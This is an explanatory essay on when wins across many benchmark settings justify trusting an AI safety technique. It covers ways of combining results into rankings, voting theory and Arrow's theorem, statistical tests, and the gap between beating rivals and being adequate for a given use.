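# When wins across many benchmark settings justify trusting a safety technique

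## What "better across many settings" can mean

An AI safety technique is a method for making an AI system less likely to cause harm. Some techniques filter the requests that reach a model or the answers that leave it. Others monitor the model while it works and raise an alarm if they detect a problem. Still others train the model to refuse dangerous requests, or steer it, which means altering its internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) while it runs. Papers that propose a new technique usually argue that it beats existing ones across a range of models and tests. How strongly that argument supports the technique depends on the exact claim, which the usual wording leaves unclear.

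### The results table

The evidence is usually a table of scores, with a row for each technique and a column for each setting. A setting is one combination of model, data, target concept and metric. For example, researchers might send one open model several hundred requests for dangerous instructions and record the share it answers. At least one row is for a baseline, meaning a rival technique or the untreated model.

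The example below uses invented numbers. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful requests that a system answers, so lower is better. P, Q, R and S stand for model families, which are groups of models that share a developer, a design and much of their training.

| | P, text | Q, text | R, text | S, text | P, images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 36 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 42 | 40 |
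| Technique A | 18 | 22 | 20 | 19 | 21 | 20 |
| Technique B | 15 | 19 | 17 | 18 | 41 | 22 |

Suppose technique B checks the words a user types. It misses requests written inside a picture, which accounts for the 41.

*SafeRI* (2026) presents a safety technique for models that take both pictures and text, and tests it on four of them. Compared with the untreated models, the average score across several safety tests rose on all four, by between 0.71 and 2.32 points out of 100. On the largest Qwen model in the comparison, which technique wins depends on whether the table includes general ability. An always-on alternative scored slightly higher than *SafeRI* on safety (89.41 against 88.88), but it reduced the model's general ability from 67.85 to 60.44, while *SafeRI* kept it at 67.64.

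Authors add settings to their benchmark tables in three main ways. One is to test more model families. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) applies a training technique to eight models from three families and concludes that it works "regardless of the underlying model scale or native architecture". Two of the three families, Qwen2 and Qwen3, are successive generations from the same developer, so the eight models are less varied than the count suggests. The paper's main comparison with rival techniques also uses a single model, while the eight-model table compares each model with its untreated version.

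Authors can also add modalities, the kinds of input or output that a model handles. *SafeNexus* (2026) looks separately for the units in a network that matter for safety with text, images and audio, then keeps only those common to all three, which it calls "modality-universal". Finally, authors can add target concepts. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) steered models towards programming languages and Shakespearean English as well as harmfulness.

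### Four statements in one sentence

An abstract that reads "our method outperforms across models" could be making any of these statements:

- The method is better on average in the settings that the authors tested.
- It is better in every one of those settings.
- It is better in most settings of that kind, including ones that nobody has tested.
- It is better in the setting where someone is about to use it.

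This distinction has long been a concern outside AI. In *Will this policy work for you?*, a presidential address to philosophers of science, Cartwright (2010) complained that advocates of randomised trials fail to distinguish "it works somewhere", "it works in general" and "it will work for us". The list above splits "it works somewhere" in two because a results table covers many settings.

"Better on average" is the easiest meaning to establish. Technique A beats technique B by 20 to 22, but this comparison assumes that the scores share a scale and that each column deserves equal weight. Without the image column, B leads by 17.25 to 19.75, and neither set of columns is inherently the right one. *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) borrows a remedy from clinical trials and recommends that, before testing, evaluators state the metric,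 the population of cases it covers, how they will gather the data, and how they will combine the scores. If they leave these choices implicit, the ranking doesn't measure a definite quantity.

According to *Position* (Oh, 2026), when a paper calls a model "state-of-the-art", readers may expect a better average score, a meaningfully large improvement, consistent wins across tasks, and a ranking that survives small changes to the benchmark. Researchers ordinarily check only the average. Technique A would not meet the expectations of consistency and stability, since it loses to B in four columns out of five and its lead depends on the fifth.

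A method can also score better by chance, because repeating the same test with different prompts or a different random seed gives somewhat different scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even a scoring method that is accurate on average can give the wrong order in a single published table. Binette and Reiter compared two ways of predicting Californian house prices, a decision tree with a typical error of $74,000 and a linear model with a typical error of about $200,000. They estimated the errors by cross-validation, the standard method of repeatedly holding back part of the data as a test. Over 50,000 repeats, the estimates were almost exactly right on average, but about 75% of the repeats ranked the worse model first.

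Saying that a technique is better in every tested setting is a stronger claim, because each difference has to be real. Suppose a technique is truly better in all 20 columns of a table, and each comparison has a 95% chance of showing it. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that the technique wins all 20 is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. Accurate results for a good technique will therefore often include a loss or two, and winning every column by a narrow margin does not prove that the technique is better in each one. The claim also depends on what counts as one setting. *SafeRI* improved the safety average on every model, which is a weaker result than improving every test on every model, and the paper notes that the aggregate changes hide variation between benchmarks.

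Saying that a technique is better in most settings of that kind requires defining the kind and testing a fair sample of it. The tested settings also have to differ enough to count as separate evidence. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, traces the difficulty to a puzzle of the philosopher Nelson Goodman: any set of observations fits several rival generalisations that differ only on unexamined cases. For example, technique B's four text columns fit "B cuts harmful output by more than half" and "B cuts harmful output by more than half when the user types the request" equally well. A single image column distinguishes between these claims, even though forty more text columns would not. Statisticians can express a claim about further settings as a prediction interval, the range that should contain the benefit in one new setting of the same kind, but this assumes that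 the new setting is of the same kind as those tested.

Authors routinely make wide claims of this sort. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding and other fields. They estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested, and found that this practice grew more common between 2022 and 2026. These papers mostly measure what models can do, not how well safety techniques work, so the figure is only a rough guide to the safety literature.

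A technique that is generally better may still not be better where someone means to use it. Cartwright gives the example of a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which combined food, health measures and education for mothers. Malnutrition fell, and World Bank evaluators credited half to three quarters of the decline to the programme and others like it in the same areas. Bangladesh copied the model, but after six years malnutrition was as common in the programme areas as elsewhere, although carers there knew more about looking after their children.

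Cartwright explains the general problem with a simple equation, Y = α + βX + W. Y is the outcome, α its starting level, X the policy, and W everything else that adds to the outcome separately from the policy. β stands for all the supporting factors the policy needs to have any effect. A trial measures the average of β over its participants, multiplied by the change in X. Unless the same equation holds in a new place and the supporting factors occur there in the same mix, the effect will be equal only by coincidence.

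In the invented table, technique B's supporting factor is that the harmful request arrives as typed text. B lowers the harmful-answer rate by 22.25 points on average in the text settings and by 1 point with images, for an average of 18 points over all five columns. In a product where half of the harmful requests arrive as images, the average reduction would be less than 12 points. In a product that accepts only typed text, it would be 22.25 points, which makes B the better choice there even though A has the better overall average. Working this out takes knowledge of the mechanism and the product as well as the average.

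A developer can also skip the chain of inference and test the technique in the product. Reynolds points out that this test replaces the step of inferring performance in use from benchmark results. Because the test does not confirm that inference, a good local result gives no reason to trust the benchmark next time.

### Better than the rivals, or good enough

All four statements are superiority claims, meaning they compare one technique with another. Someone deciding whether to rely on a technique usually also needs an adequacy claim, which is a claim that the technique keeps failures below a level acceptable for the intended use.

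A technique can be better than no defence in every setting and still be inadequate. Technique A halves the failure rate in every column, from an average of 40% to 20%, but it still lets through one harmful request in five. That probably makes it useless for a chatbot that might explain how to make a weapon, especially if users keep trying. If attempts succeed or fail independently, a user who tries ten times gets at least one harmful answer 99% of the time without a defence and 89% of the time with technique A. Conversely, a technique that fails once in 10,000 requests may be adequate for a particular use even if a rival fails only once in 20,000.

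Reynolds illustrates an adequacy test with invented figures for a law firm that uses an AI assistant to draft research memos, which lawyers then review. The firm will accept serious defects in at most 3% of the final memos. On one type of request, review cuts defective memos from 52 in 200 to 18 in 200. This is a reduction of about two thirds, but the adequacy claim fails because the remaining rate is 9%, and even the lower statistical bound, 5.9%, is above the tolerance. On another type, one defective memo in 200 remains and the upper bound is 2.35%, so the claim is supported. With two defects in 200, the upper bound would be 3.11%, and Reynolds classes the claim as unresolved even though the observed rate is only 1%. An adequacy claim therefore needs a tolerance, which no benchmark can supply, and enough cases to set an upper bound on the true rate.

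Reports of gains can hide how much risk remains. Reynolds describes a hypothetical test of 100 items in which ten carry a high expected loss both before and after a change to the system. Every measure of change is zero, but the ten items remain just as dangerous. Similar confusion has appeared in marketing. According to Reynolds, vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

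### How readers take unqualified claims

*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers supply the missing qualifications themselves, in which case leaving them out would matter little. A generic is a general statement without a qualifier such as "some", "most" or "in this study", for example "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". The researchers took 18 conclusions from psychology and medical journals and wrote each in three ways: as a generic, in the past tense, and with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". They showed the conclusions to 192 lay people and 240 people with advanced degrees, mostly psychologists and biomedical researchers. They also collected 50 sets of responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, two language models that newer ones have since overtaken. Every participant saw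 all 18 conclusions, six in each wording, and rated on five-point scales how widely each applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to act on it or read further.

Readers rated generics as the broadest wording. Using the past tense lowered perceived breadth by 0.36 points, and hedging lowered it by 0.30. Psychologists rated the breadth of generics 0.32 points lower than lay people did, and biomedical researchers rated it 0.48 lower. People with advanced degrees in other fields did not differ reliably from lay people, though those groups were small. ChatGPT-5 rated the breadth of generics 0.25 points higher than lay people did, and DeepSeek rated it 0.53 higher. The two models also rated generics as more credible, by 1.05 and 0.69 points respectively. When asked how best to report a finding, 64% of the people who chose a wording preferred "this study suggests" and 6% preferred the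 bare generic. ChatGPT-5 picked the bare generic in 52% of its responses.

The differences between human groups are modest, and the participants read isolated sentences about health and psychology, not papers about AI. Their ratings of breadth may also partly reflect how sweeping a sentence sounds rather than what they believe. Still, the results suggest a risk for safety claims. A specialist who reads "outperforms across models" may mentally add "on these benchmarks", but an official or a product manager from another field may not, and a chatbot's summary could broaden the claim further. Putting conclusions in the past tense helps little, since lay people still read them as much more general than psychologists did. Oh recommends plainer labels such as "ranks first on this benchmark", together with win rates and effect sizes, because even a modest label can sound like a claim of general superiority.

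Several kinds of evidence help determine what we can conclude from a technique's wins across many settings. Voting theory and the statistics of meta-analysis address which conclusions a grid of results can support at all. Re-analyses of existing tables check whether the same technique still wins when the scores are combined differently. Controlled experiments compare techniques under the same conditions, and other tests try them in settings their designers did not have in mind. Deployment adds evidence from places where people rely on them.

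## Ways of turning many results into one ranking

In the invented table above, technique A has the better average, but technique B scores better in four of the five columns, so the winner depends on how one combines the columns. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, distinguish cardinal benchmarks, which combine the scores themselves, from ordinal benchmarks, which use only the order of the entrants in each setting. An ordinal benchmark works like an election in which each setting's order is one ballot, so voting theory applies to it directly.

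### The rules and what they discard

In the formulas below, n is the number of settings, m is the number of techniques, and N(A,B) is the number of settings in which A does better than B.

The arithmetic mean adds up a technique's scores and divides by the number of settings:

mean(A) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

The mean reflects the size of every difference but not the spread of the scores. Failure rates of 20%, 20% and 20% have the same mean as 0%, 0% and 60%. Averaging also assumes that the scores share a common scale. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) accepts this assumption for closely related problems, such as databases on one disease from different institutions, but doubts it elsewhere. Zhang and Hardt point out that even when scores share a scale, improvements may come more easily in some settings, and the mean then rewards progress in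 those settings most. However, each technique's mean depends only on its own scores, so adding another technique can't change which of two others ranks higher.

Another simple rule is to count first places:

first(A) = the number of settings in which A has the best score

Ranking options by their number of first places ignores all lower placements. Young (1994) gives an example in *Optimal Group Decisions* in which 21 voters rank three options, which get 8, 7 and 6 first places. The other 13 voters all rank the option with 8 first places last. For the option with 6, 14 voters rank it second and only one ranks it last.

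The mean win rate is the average share of rivals that a technique beats:

win rate(A) = [N(A,B) + N(A,C) + …] / [n × (m − 1)]

Zhang and Hardt divide by m instead of m − 1, which changes the numbers but not the order. HELM, a large test suite for language models, uses this rule. Without ties, it gives the same order as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that awards m − 1 points for first place, m − 2 for second, and so on down to 0 for last, because a technique's points in a setting equal the number of techniques it beats there. With ties, the orders can differ, because a tie gives neither technique a win, while the Borda count usually gives each half a point. According to *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026), benchmarks increasingly use the Borda count too. Both rules ignore how large each win is and which technique lost, so beating a weak baseline counts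 as much as beating the strongest rival.

Pairwise majority compares techniques two at a time:

A ranks above B if N(A,B) > N(B,A)

Whether A ranks above B depends only on how those two performed. However, the rule treats a majority of 5 to 4 the same as one of 9 to 0, and it can produce a cycle in which A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A.

Kemeny's rule avoids cycles by scoring whole orders. For each possible order, it counts the disagreements with the results:

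disagreements(order) = the sum of N(B,A) over every pair in which the order places A above B

The final ranking is the order with the fewest disagreements. This method uses the size of each majority but discards the margins within settings. The computation also grows quickly, because m techniques have m! possible orders. A computer can still check every order for five techniques (120) or ten (about 3.6 million), but large leaderboards need more efficient methods or approximations.

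The Bradley-Terry model assigns each technique a strength, θ, and assumes that the difference in strength determines how often one technique beats another:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed wins most probable. LMArena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous language models, ranks models this way. The method is convenient when some pairs have been compared more often than others. If every pair has been compared equally often, it produces the same order as the mean win rate. It can't represent a cycle, because it places all the techniques on a single line. Adding more techniques can also distort the results. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) shows this with Elo, the chess rating system, which has the same form. In the paper's example,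 player A beats player C 90% of the time, but Elo predicts only 63% when the pool includes ten copies of a middling player B.

### One set of results under each rule

Zhang and Hardt use an example with nine settings and three entrants to show how much the rankings from the ordinal rules can differ. They then add a fourth entrant without changing the order of the original three in any setting.

| Number of settings | Order of three techniques | Order with technique 4 |
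|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

With three techniques and nine settings, technique 1 beats technique 2 by 6 to 3, technique 2 beats technique 3 by 7 to 2, and technique 3 beats technique 1 by 5 to 4, so the majorities form a cycle. Techniques 1 and 2 each have ten wins in total, and technique 3 has seven. Dividing by m, as Zhang and Hardt do, gives mean win rates of 10/27, 10/27 and 7/27.

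Kemeny's rule gives the order 1, 2, 3. This order disagrees with three results between techniques 1 and 2, two between 2 and 3, and five between 1 and 3, or ten in total. The next best order is 2, 3, 1, with twelve disagreements. The Bradley-Terry model gives techniques 1 and 2 equal strength and predicts that technique 1 beats technique 3 in 61% of settings, but it does so in only 44%.

Technique 4 never comes first, but it loses to technique 2 in all nine settings and to technique 1 in only six. Including it therefore adds more wins to technique 2's total than to technique 1's. The mean win rates become 16/36 for technique 1, 19/36 for technique 2, 9/36 for technique 3 and 10/36 for technique 4. (Zhang and Hardt print 17/36 for technique 1, but counting the wins gives 16/36, and the order is the same either way.) Kemeny's rule still puts technique 1 first, since the order 1, 2, 4, 3 has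 15 disagreements and the next-best order, 2, 1, 4, 3, has 18.

| Rule | Three techniques | Four techniques |
|---|---|---|
| First places | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Mean win rate | 1 and 2 tie, then 3 | 2, 1, 4, 3 |
| Pairwise majority | Cycle | Cycle |
| Kemeny's rule | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| Bradley-Terry model | 1 and 2 tie, then 3 | 2, 1, 4, 3 |

An author who prefers technique 2 could therefore give it the highest mean win rate just by adding technique 4 to the comparison. That addition doesn't make technique 2 the winner under Kemeny's rule here, but in other tables an extra entrant can reverse the order the rule produces, as Arrow's theorem on ranking rules implies.

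### Choosing a rule by its properties

The Marquis de Condorcet, who published a founding work of voting theory in 1785, objected to the Borda count on these grounds. In an example that Young retells, 81 voters rank Peter, Paul and Jack. Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, yet the Borda count puts Paul first by 109 points to 101 because Paul beats Jack by a larger majority. Condorcet complained that the count uses votes about Jack to rank Peter and Paul. Similarly, in a results table, margins over a weak baseline can determine which of two stronger techniques ranks first.

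Lanctot and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, propose choosing a rule by the properties an evaluator needs, an approach they call Voting-as-Evaluation. One property is that a technique that beats every rival by a majority should come first. Another is that a technique that comes first in two separate groups of settings should also come first in the merged group. It would be odd to call a technique the best on text and the best on images but not the best on both together. The Borda count has the merging property but can fail to put first a technique that beats every rival, as it did with Peter. Kemeny's rule always puts such a technique first but lacks the merging property. No rule that returns a definite winner has both properties.

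The authors favour maximal lotteries, which have both because they return probabilities instead of one winner. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that no other set can beat on average in head-to-head votes. For the three techniques above, the probabilities are 5/9, 1/9 and 3/9. Technique 4 gets a probability of zero when it is added, and the others don't change. This stability is impressive, but a developer who must install one technique can do little with a lottery except take it as a warning that the results contain a cycle.

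*VOTE'N'RANK* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) offers eight rules and leaves the choice to the user. They include counting first places, the Borda count and two rules based on majorities. Copeland's rule subtracts the number of rivals that beat a technique from the number it beats, and minimax ranks techniques by their worst defeat. The toolkit omits Kemeny's rule because of the computation it requires. Users can also give groups of settings equal weight, however many settings each contains. In the invented table from the previous section, this would turn technique B's lead of four columns to one into a tie, since the four text columns would share one vote and the image column would have the other. The weighting matters as much as the choice of rule, and authors can give one kind of test more weight without noticing, by running more tests of that kind.

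### Why the settings disagree

Choosing a ranking method sensibly also requires some idea of why the settings disagree. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, contrast two views of voting. On one view, some candidates really are better than others, each ballot is a noisy estimate of their quality, and the purpose of the vote is to find the truth. On the other, voters have different preferences and the purpose is to find a good compromise. Both views can apply to a results table, since two settings may rank techniques differently because each has only a few hundred prompts and chance affected the scores, or because they reward different things, as the text and image columns of the invented table do.

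If the settings are noisy measurements of one quality, Condorcet's jury theorem gives a reason to trust the majority. Suppose each voter, here a setting, has the same chance, above one half, of identifying the better of two options, and the voters err independently. Then the option with more votes is more likely to be the better one, and the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. Young gives an example in which 100 voters, each right 60% of the time, split 55 to 45. This split is about 58 times as likely if the majority is right as if it is wrong.

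For three or more options, the same reasoning leads to Kemeny's rule. Assume that every ballot has the same probability p, above one half, of ordering any given pair correctly. If s is the number of pairwise results that agree with a proposed order, and M is the total number of pairwise results, the probability of the observed results under that order is proportional to

pˢ × (1 − p)^(M − s)

Because p is greater than 1 − p, the most likely order is the one with the most agreements, and so the fewest disagreements. Independent judgements about pairs could make a single ballot circular, so *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives* (2012) describes a version that redraws any circular ballot. When the majorities among three options form a cycle, the method ignores the win with the smallest majority. In the nine-setting example, that is technique 3's 5 to 4 win over technique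 1, so the order is 1, 2, 3.

The most likely order may still be quite unlikely to be correct. In that example, 17 of the 27 pairwise results agree with the order 1, 2, 3, while 15 agree with the order 2, 3, 1. If p is 0.6, the first order is only 2.25 times as likely as the second. If all six possible orders were equally likely beforehand, the first has a 47% chance of being correct.

A different assumption about the noise leads to a different rule. Conitzer and Sandholm show that the Borda count finds the most likely winner if each step down a ballot halves the chance of finding the truly best option there. With three options, the best would come first with probability 4/7, second with 2/7 and last with 1/7. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, found that the Borda count sometimes gives a sharper estimate of the best option, although Condorcet's approach finds the most likely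 full order. An evaluator needs to know what kind of errors the settings introduce to prefer one rule on these grounds.

An outside standard can help in choosing how to combine rankings. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) compared several ways of combining language models' rankings of one another's answers, and Kemeny's rule agreed most closely and consistently with human rankings. For a safety technique, the natural standard would be its performance in use, which a developer doesn't know before deployment.

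More accurate settings should also get more weight if the aim is to find the truth. The best weight for a voter who is right with probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), so a voter who is right 90% of the time should get about 5.4 times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time. But if the settings reward different things, the weights should reflect how much each matters to the user, even if the most important settings are the noisiest.

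### Shared errors

The jury argument fails when errors are correlated across settings. Suppose that each setting has a 60% chance of favouring the better technique and that technique A wins 16 settings out of 20. If the errors are independent, this result is about 130 times more likely if A is better than if its rival is. But suppose the 20 settings are five tests, each run on four models so similar that all four give the same result on every test. Then there are only five independent results, of which A wins four, and the ratio falls to about 3.4.

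A bias shared across settings does more damage than repetition. If one automatic grader scores every setting and mistakes evasive answers for safe ones, all the settings will tend to favour the more evasive technique, and adding settings will make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that if ballots can depend on one another in any way, every voting rule gives the most likely answer under some model of the noise. In that case, there is no reason to choose a rule just because it is a maximum-likelihood estimate.

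### Telling noise from real differences

Researchers can directly test why settings disagree by repeating each one with new prompts and random seeds. If the order of two techniques often flips within a setting, noise explains much of the disagreement. If the order stays the same within each setting but differs between settings, the settings probably reward different things. Researchers can also check whether some feature, such as modality or model family, predicts which technique will win in settings they have not yet examined. Neither check will reveal a grader's bias, which persists when settings are repeated, so researchers also need to try a different grader.

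A single measure of agreement is not enough. Kendall's W, in its usual form, runs from 0 when the rankings show no overall agreement to 1 when they are identical. (Zhang and Hardt reverse the scale to measure diversity.) In the nine-setting example, it is about 0.04. Such a low value could come from random rankings or from three groups of settings, each with its own consistent ranking.

Pairwise counts hide this distinction too. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues construct two populations of users who rank six language models, a to f. In the first, 60% of users rank them from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. The second contains ten equal groups with varied rankings. Every pairwise count is the same in both, so the Bradley-Terry model produces the same order, a to f. But 40% of users in the first population rank model a last, compared with 20% in the second.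 The mean win rate, pairwise majority and Kemeny's rule also use only pairwise counts, so they can't distinguish the two populations either. If the users were benchmark settings and the models were safety techniques, a developer would want to know that the top-ranked technique came last in 40% of settings.

Full rankings preserve this information. Gordienko and colleagues check whether they can arrange models along a line so that each metric has one peak, with models doing steadily worse on that metric the further they are from its peak. If they can, the disagreement between metrics has a simple structure, but the metrics may still measure different qualities. For example, accuracy could peak at one end of the line and speed at the other.

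### Testing whether a lead is chance

Statistical tests check only whether equally good techniques could easily have produced the observed lead. The sign test uses just the number of wins. At the usual 5% level, Demšar's table requires 8 wins out of 9, 15 out of 20, or 18 out of 25. In the nine-setting example, none of the majorities among the original three techniques is large enough. The sample size is the number of independent settings, so adding prompts to a setting makes its score more precise but doesn't count as another win.

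Demšar prefers the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two techniques, because it takes some account of margins. It ranks the differences from smallest to largest and adds up the ranks for each technique. In the earlier invented table, technique B leads by 3, 3, 3 and 1 points in the text columns and trails by 20 with images. The 1-point lead gets rank 1, the three tied leads each get rank 3 (the average of 2, 3 and 4), and the loss gets rank 5. The leads add up to 10, so the loss counts for more than any single lead but less than the four together, whereas in the mean it outweighs them.

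Some authors count only wins that are statistically significant within a setting. Demšar argues that this makes the comparison less reliable. If one technique beat another in all of 1,000 independent settings, but never by a significant margin, the count of significant wins would be zero, even though luck would be a very poor explanation for the results.

With three or more techniques, the Friedman test checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If R₁ to R_m are the average ranks, the test statistic is

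χ² = [12n / (m(m + 1))] × [R₁² + R₂² + … + R_m² − m(m + 1)² / 4]

In the nine-setting example, the average ranks are 1.89, 1.89 and 2.22. These give a test statistic of 0.67, well below the roughly 6 needed for significance at the 5% level. The rules therefore produced different orders from differences between techniques that could easily be due to chance. But the test compares average ranks, so it misses real differences that cancel out between groups of settings.

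A significant Friedman result shows that some techniques differ but not which ones. Researchers often follow it with the Nemenyi test, which counts two techniques as different if their average ranks are at least q × √(m(m + 1) / 6n) apart, where m is the number of techniques, n is the number of settings, and q comes from a table and grows with m. Demšar compared a decision-tree program and three modified versions of it on 14 data sets. The Friedman test found a difference, but the largest gap in average rank was 1.18 and the Nemenyi test required 1.25. Comparing the modified versions only with the original takes fewer comparisons, which lowers the threshold to 1.16, and one version passed. Demšar recommends this approach for showing that a new method improves on an existing one.

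Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, object that average ranks depend on which other methods are included. In one example, methods A and B each win ten of 20 data sets by equal margins, so a direct comparison shows no difference. When three more methods are added, the average ranks of A and B are 2 and 3.5, a significant difference under the mean-rank test. Adding strong methods can also hide a real difference. In a simulation where B was truly better than A, the sign test detected the difference 94% of the time, but the mean-rank test detected it less than 5% of the time when three much better methods were included.

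This could easily happen in a paper that presents a new technique alongside weakened versions of it. Suppose the new technique and an older rival each win half the settings, and the paper also includes three weakened versions, which the new technique always beats. The weakened versions beat the rival in the settings the new technique wins and lose to it in the rest. The new technique's mean win rate is then 87.5% and the rival's is 50%, although each beats the other in half the settings.

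As a remedy, Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing each pair with the sign test or the Wilcoxon test, and setting a stricter threshold to allow for the number of comparisons. They also point to Bayesian versions of both tests. They compared two versions of naive Bayes, a simple classifier, on 54 data sets, alongside different pairs of other entrants. The mean-rank test found a significant difference between the two versions with seven of the ten pairs, but not with the other three. The Wilcoxon test gave a p-value of 0.0002 every time. Extra entrants still make the threshold stricter if researchers test every pair, but their scores no longer affect the comparison between the original two.

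## What the impossibility theorems prove, and whether they apply

In the nine-setting example above, adding a fourth technique changed the order of two others under the mean win rate. Some rules prevent such reversals, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that any such rule must lack some other desirable property. Zhang and Hardt restate his theorem for benchmarks, treating settings as voters and entrants as candidates. The theorem concerns five conditions that most people would want a ranking rule to meet.

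| Condition | Meaning | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule gives an answer whatever the order of the techniques in each setting | Any rule that gives up when it finds a cycle |
| Ordering | The answer is one ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | Pairwise majority |
| Unanimity (or weak Pareto) | If A does better than B in every setting, A ranks above B | Counting first places, since A and B tie if neither ever comes first |
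| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of A and B depends only on which of them did better in each setting | Mean win rate, Kemeny's rule |
| Non-dictatorship | No single setting always decides the order | Ranking by one setting and using the others only to break ties |

With at least three techniques and two settings, no rule that uses only the techniques' rankings in each setting can meet all five conditions.

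Independence is the most demanding of the conditions. In Arrow's version, the list of techniques stays fixed while their results vary. If a developer retrains technique C and it moves up in a few settings, the overall order of A and B must not change. Zhang and Hardt let the list vary too, so in their version adding a technique must not reorder the others either.

### Why the conditions conflict

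The conflict is easiest to see for a rule that treats all settings alike and all techniques alike. Under independence, such a rule can compare two techniques only by how many settings each wins. Suppose the techniques rank, from best to worst, ABC in one setting, BCA in a second and CAB in a third. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two settings to one. Ranking the winner of each 2 to 1 result higher produces a cycle, and ranking the loser higher produces the reverse cycle. The rule must therefore treat every 2 to 1 result as a tie.

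But suppose the orders are A, B, C in two settings and B, C, A in the third. A beats both B and C by 2 to 1, so it ties with each of them, and B and C must tie as well. Yet B did better than C in all three settings, so unanimity puts B above C.

Arrow's theorem also covers rules that give settings unequal weight. *An impossibility theorem for amalgamating evidence* (Stegenga, 2011) gives a four-step proof adapted from one by the economist John Geanakoplos.

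If a technique B comes either first or last in each setting, it must also come first or last overall. Otherwise, some technique A would rank at least as high as B overall, and B at least as high as some technique C, so A would rank at least as high as C. We could then rearrange the results so that C beats A in every setting while B keeps its first and last places. By independence, B's overall position relative to A and to C would stay the same, so A would still rank at least as high as C. But by unanimity, C must now rank above A, which is a contradiction.

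Next, we start with B last in every setting, and therefore last overall, and we move it to first place in one setting at a time. By the end, B is first overall. Since it can never be in between, it must jump from last to first overall when we change one particular setting, called the pivotal setting.

The pivotal setting determines every comparison that doesn't involve B. Suppose A does better than C in the pivotal setting. Put B between them there, first in the settings that changed earlier, and last in the remaining settings. A now compares with B in every setting as it did just before the jump, when B was last overall, so A ranks above B. B compares with C in every setting as it did just after the jump, when B was first overall, so B ranks above C. A therefore ranks above C, however the two compare in the other settings. By independence, this holds wherever B is placed.

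The same argument works for any technique in the role of B. If different settings decided different pairs, we could choose their results to produce a cycle, so one setting, called a dictator, must decide every pair.

The proof shows that every rule breaks some condition on some conceivable set of results, but not that a particular results table leads to such a violation.

### Two techniques, or many

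The theorem applies only when there are at least three techniques to compare. With two, ordinary majority voting works well. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that meets four conditions, which List and Pettit (2004) describe in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. The rule must give a result for any combination of votes, count every voter equally, and treat the two options alike. Also, if a voter switches to an option that was leading or tied, that option must win.

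Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't apply to a claim that a technique beats one baseline in 14 of 20 settings. But May's theorem doesn't establish that the settings deserve equal weight. Equal weighting was also the problem with technique B's lead of four columns to one in the first invented table.

A claim to be the best of many techniques has no such protection. If one technique beats each of its rivals by a majority, calling it the best is reasonable, but such a technique may not exist, because the majority results can form a cycle in which every technique loses to another. Asking only for a winner instead of a full ranking doesn't solve the problem in general. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, notes that similar impossibility results return once the choice has to meet some reasonable consistency requirements. Gordienko and colleagues suggest using a shortlist when there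 is no single winner, made up of the smallest group in which every member beats every technique outside it. A developer can then choose from the shortlist on other grounds.

### Chaining results from different papers

If one paper shows that A beats B and another shows that B beats C, it doesn't follow that A beats C. Readers often combine separate comparisons this way, and the invented failure rates below show why the inference is invalid.

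| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Technique A | 10% | 40% |
| Technique B | 15% | 20% |
| Technique C | 8% | 25% |

One paper tests A and B on text and correctly reports that A is better. Another tests B and C on images and correctly reports that B is better. But C beats A on both text and images. This is possible because each paper's result holds only for the setting it tested.

Using the same settings in both papers helps, but it doesn't always guarantee that A beats C in most of them. In the three-setting cycle, A beats B in two settings and B beats C in two, but both results occur together in only one setting, so A is certain to beat C only there. In general, if A beats B in a share p of the settings and B beats C in a share q of the same settings, A must beat C in a share of at least p + q − 1. If both win rates are 70%, A is guaranteed to beat C in only 40% of the settings. To guarantee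 that A beats C in most settings, the two rates must add up to more than 150%, as they do when both are above 75%. Comparing A with C directly is better than either calculation.

### Sources of evidence as voters

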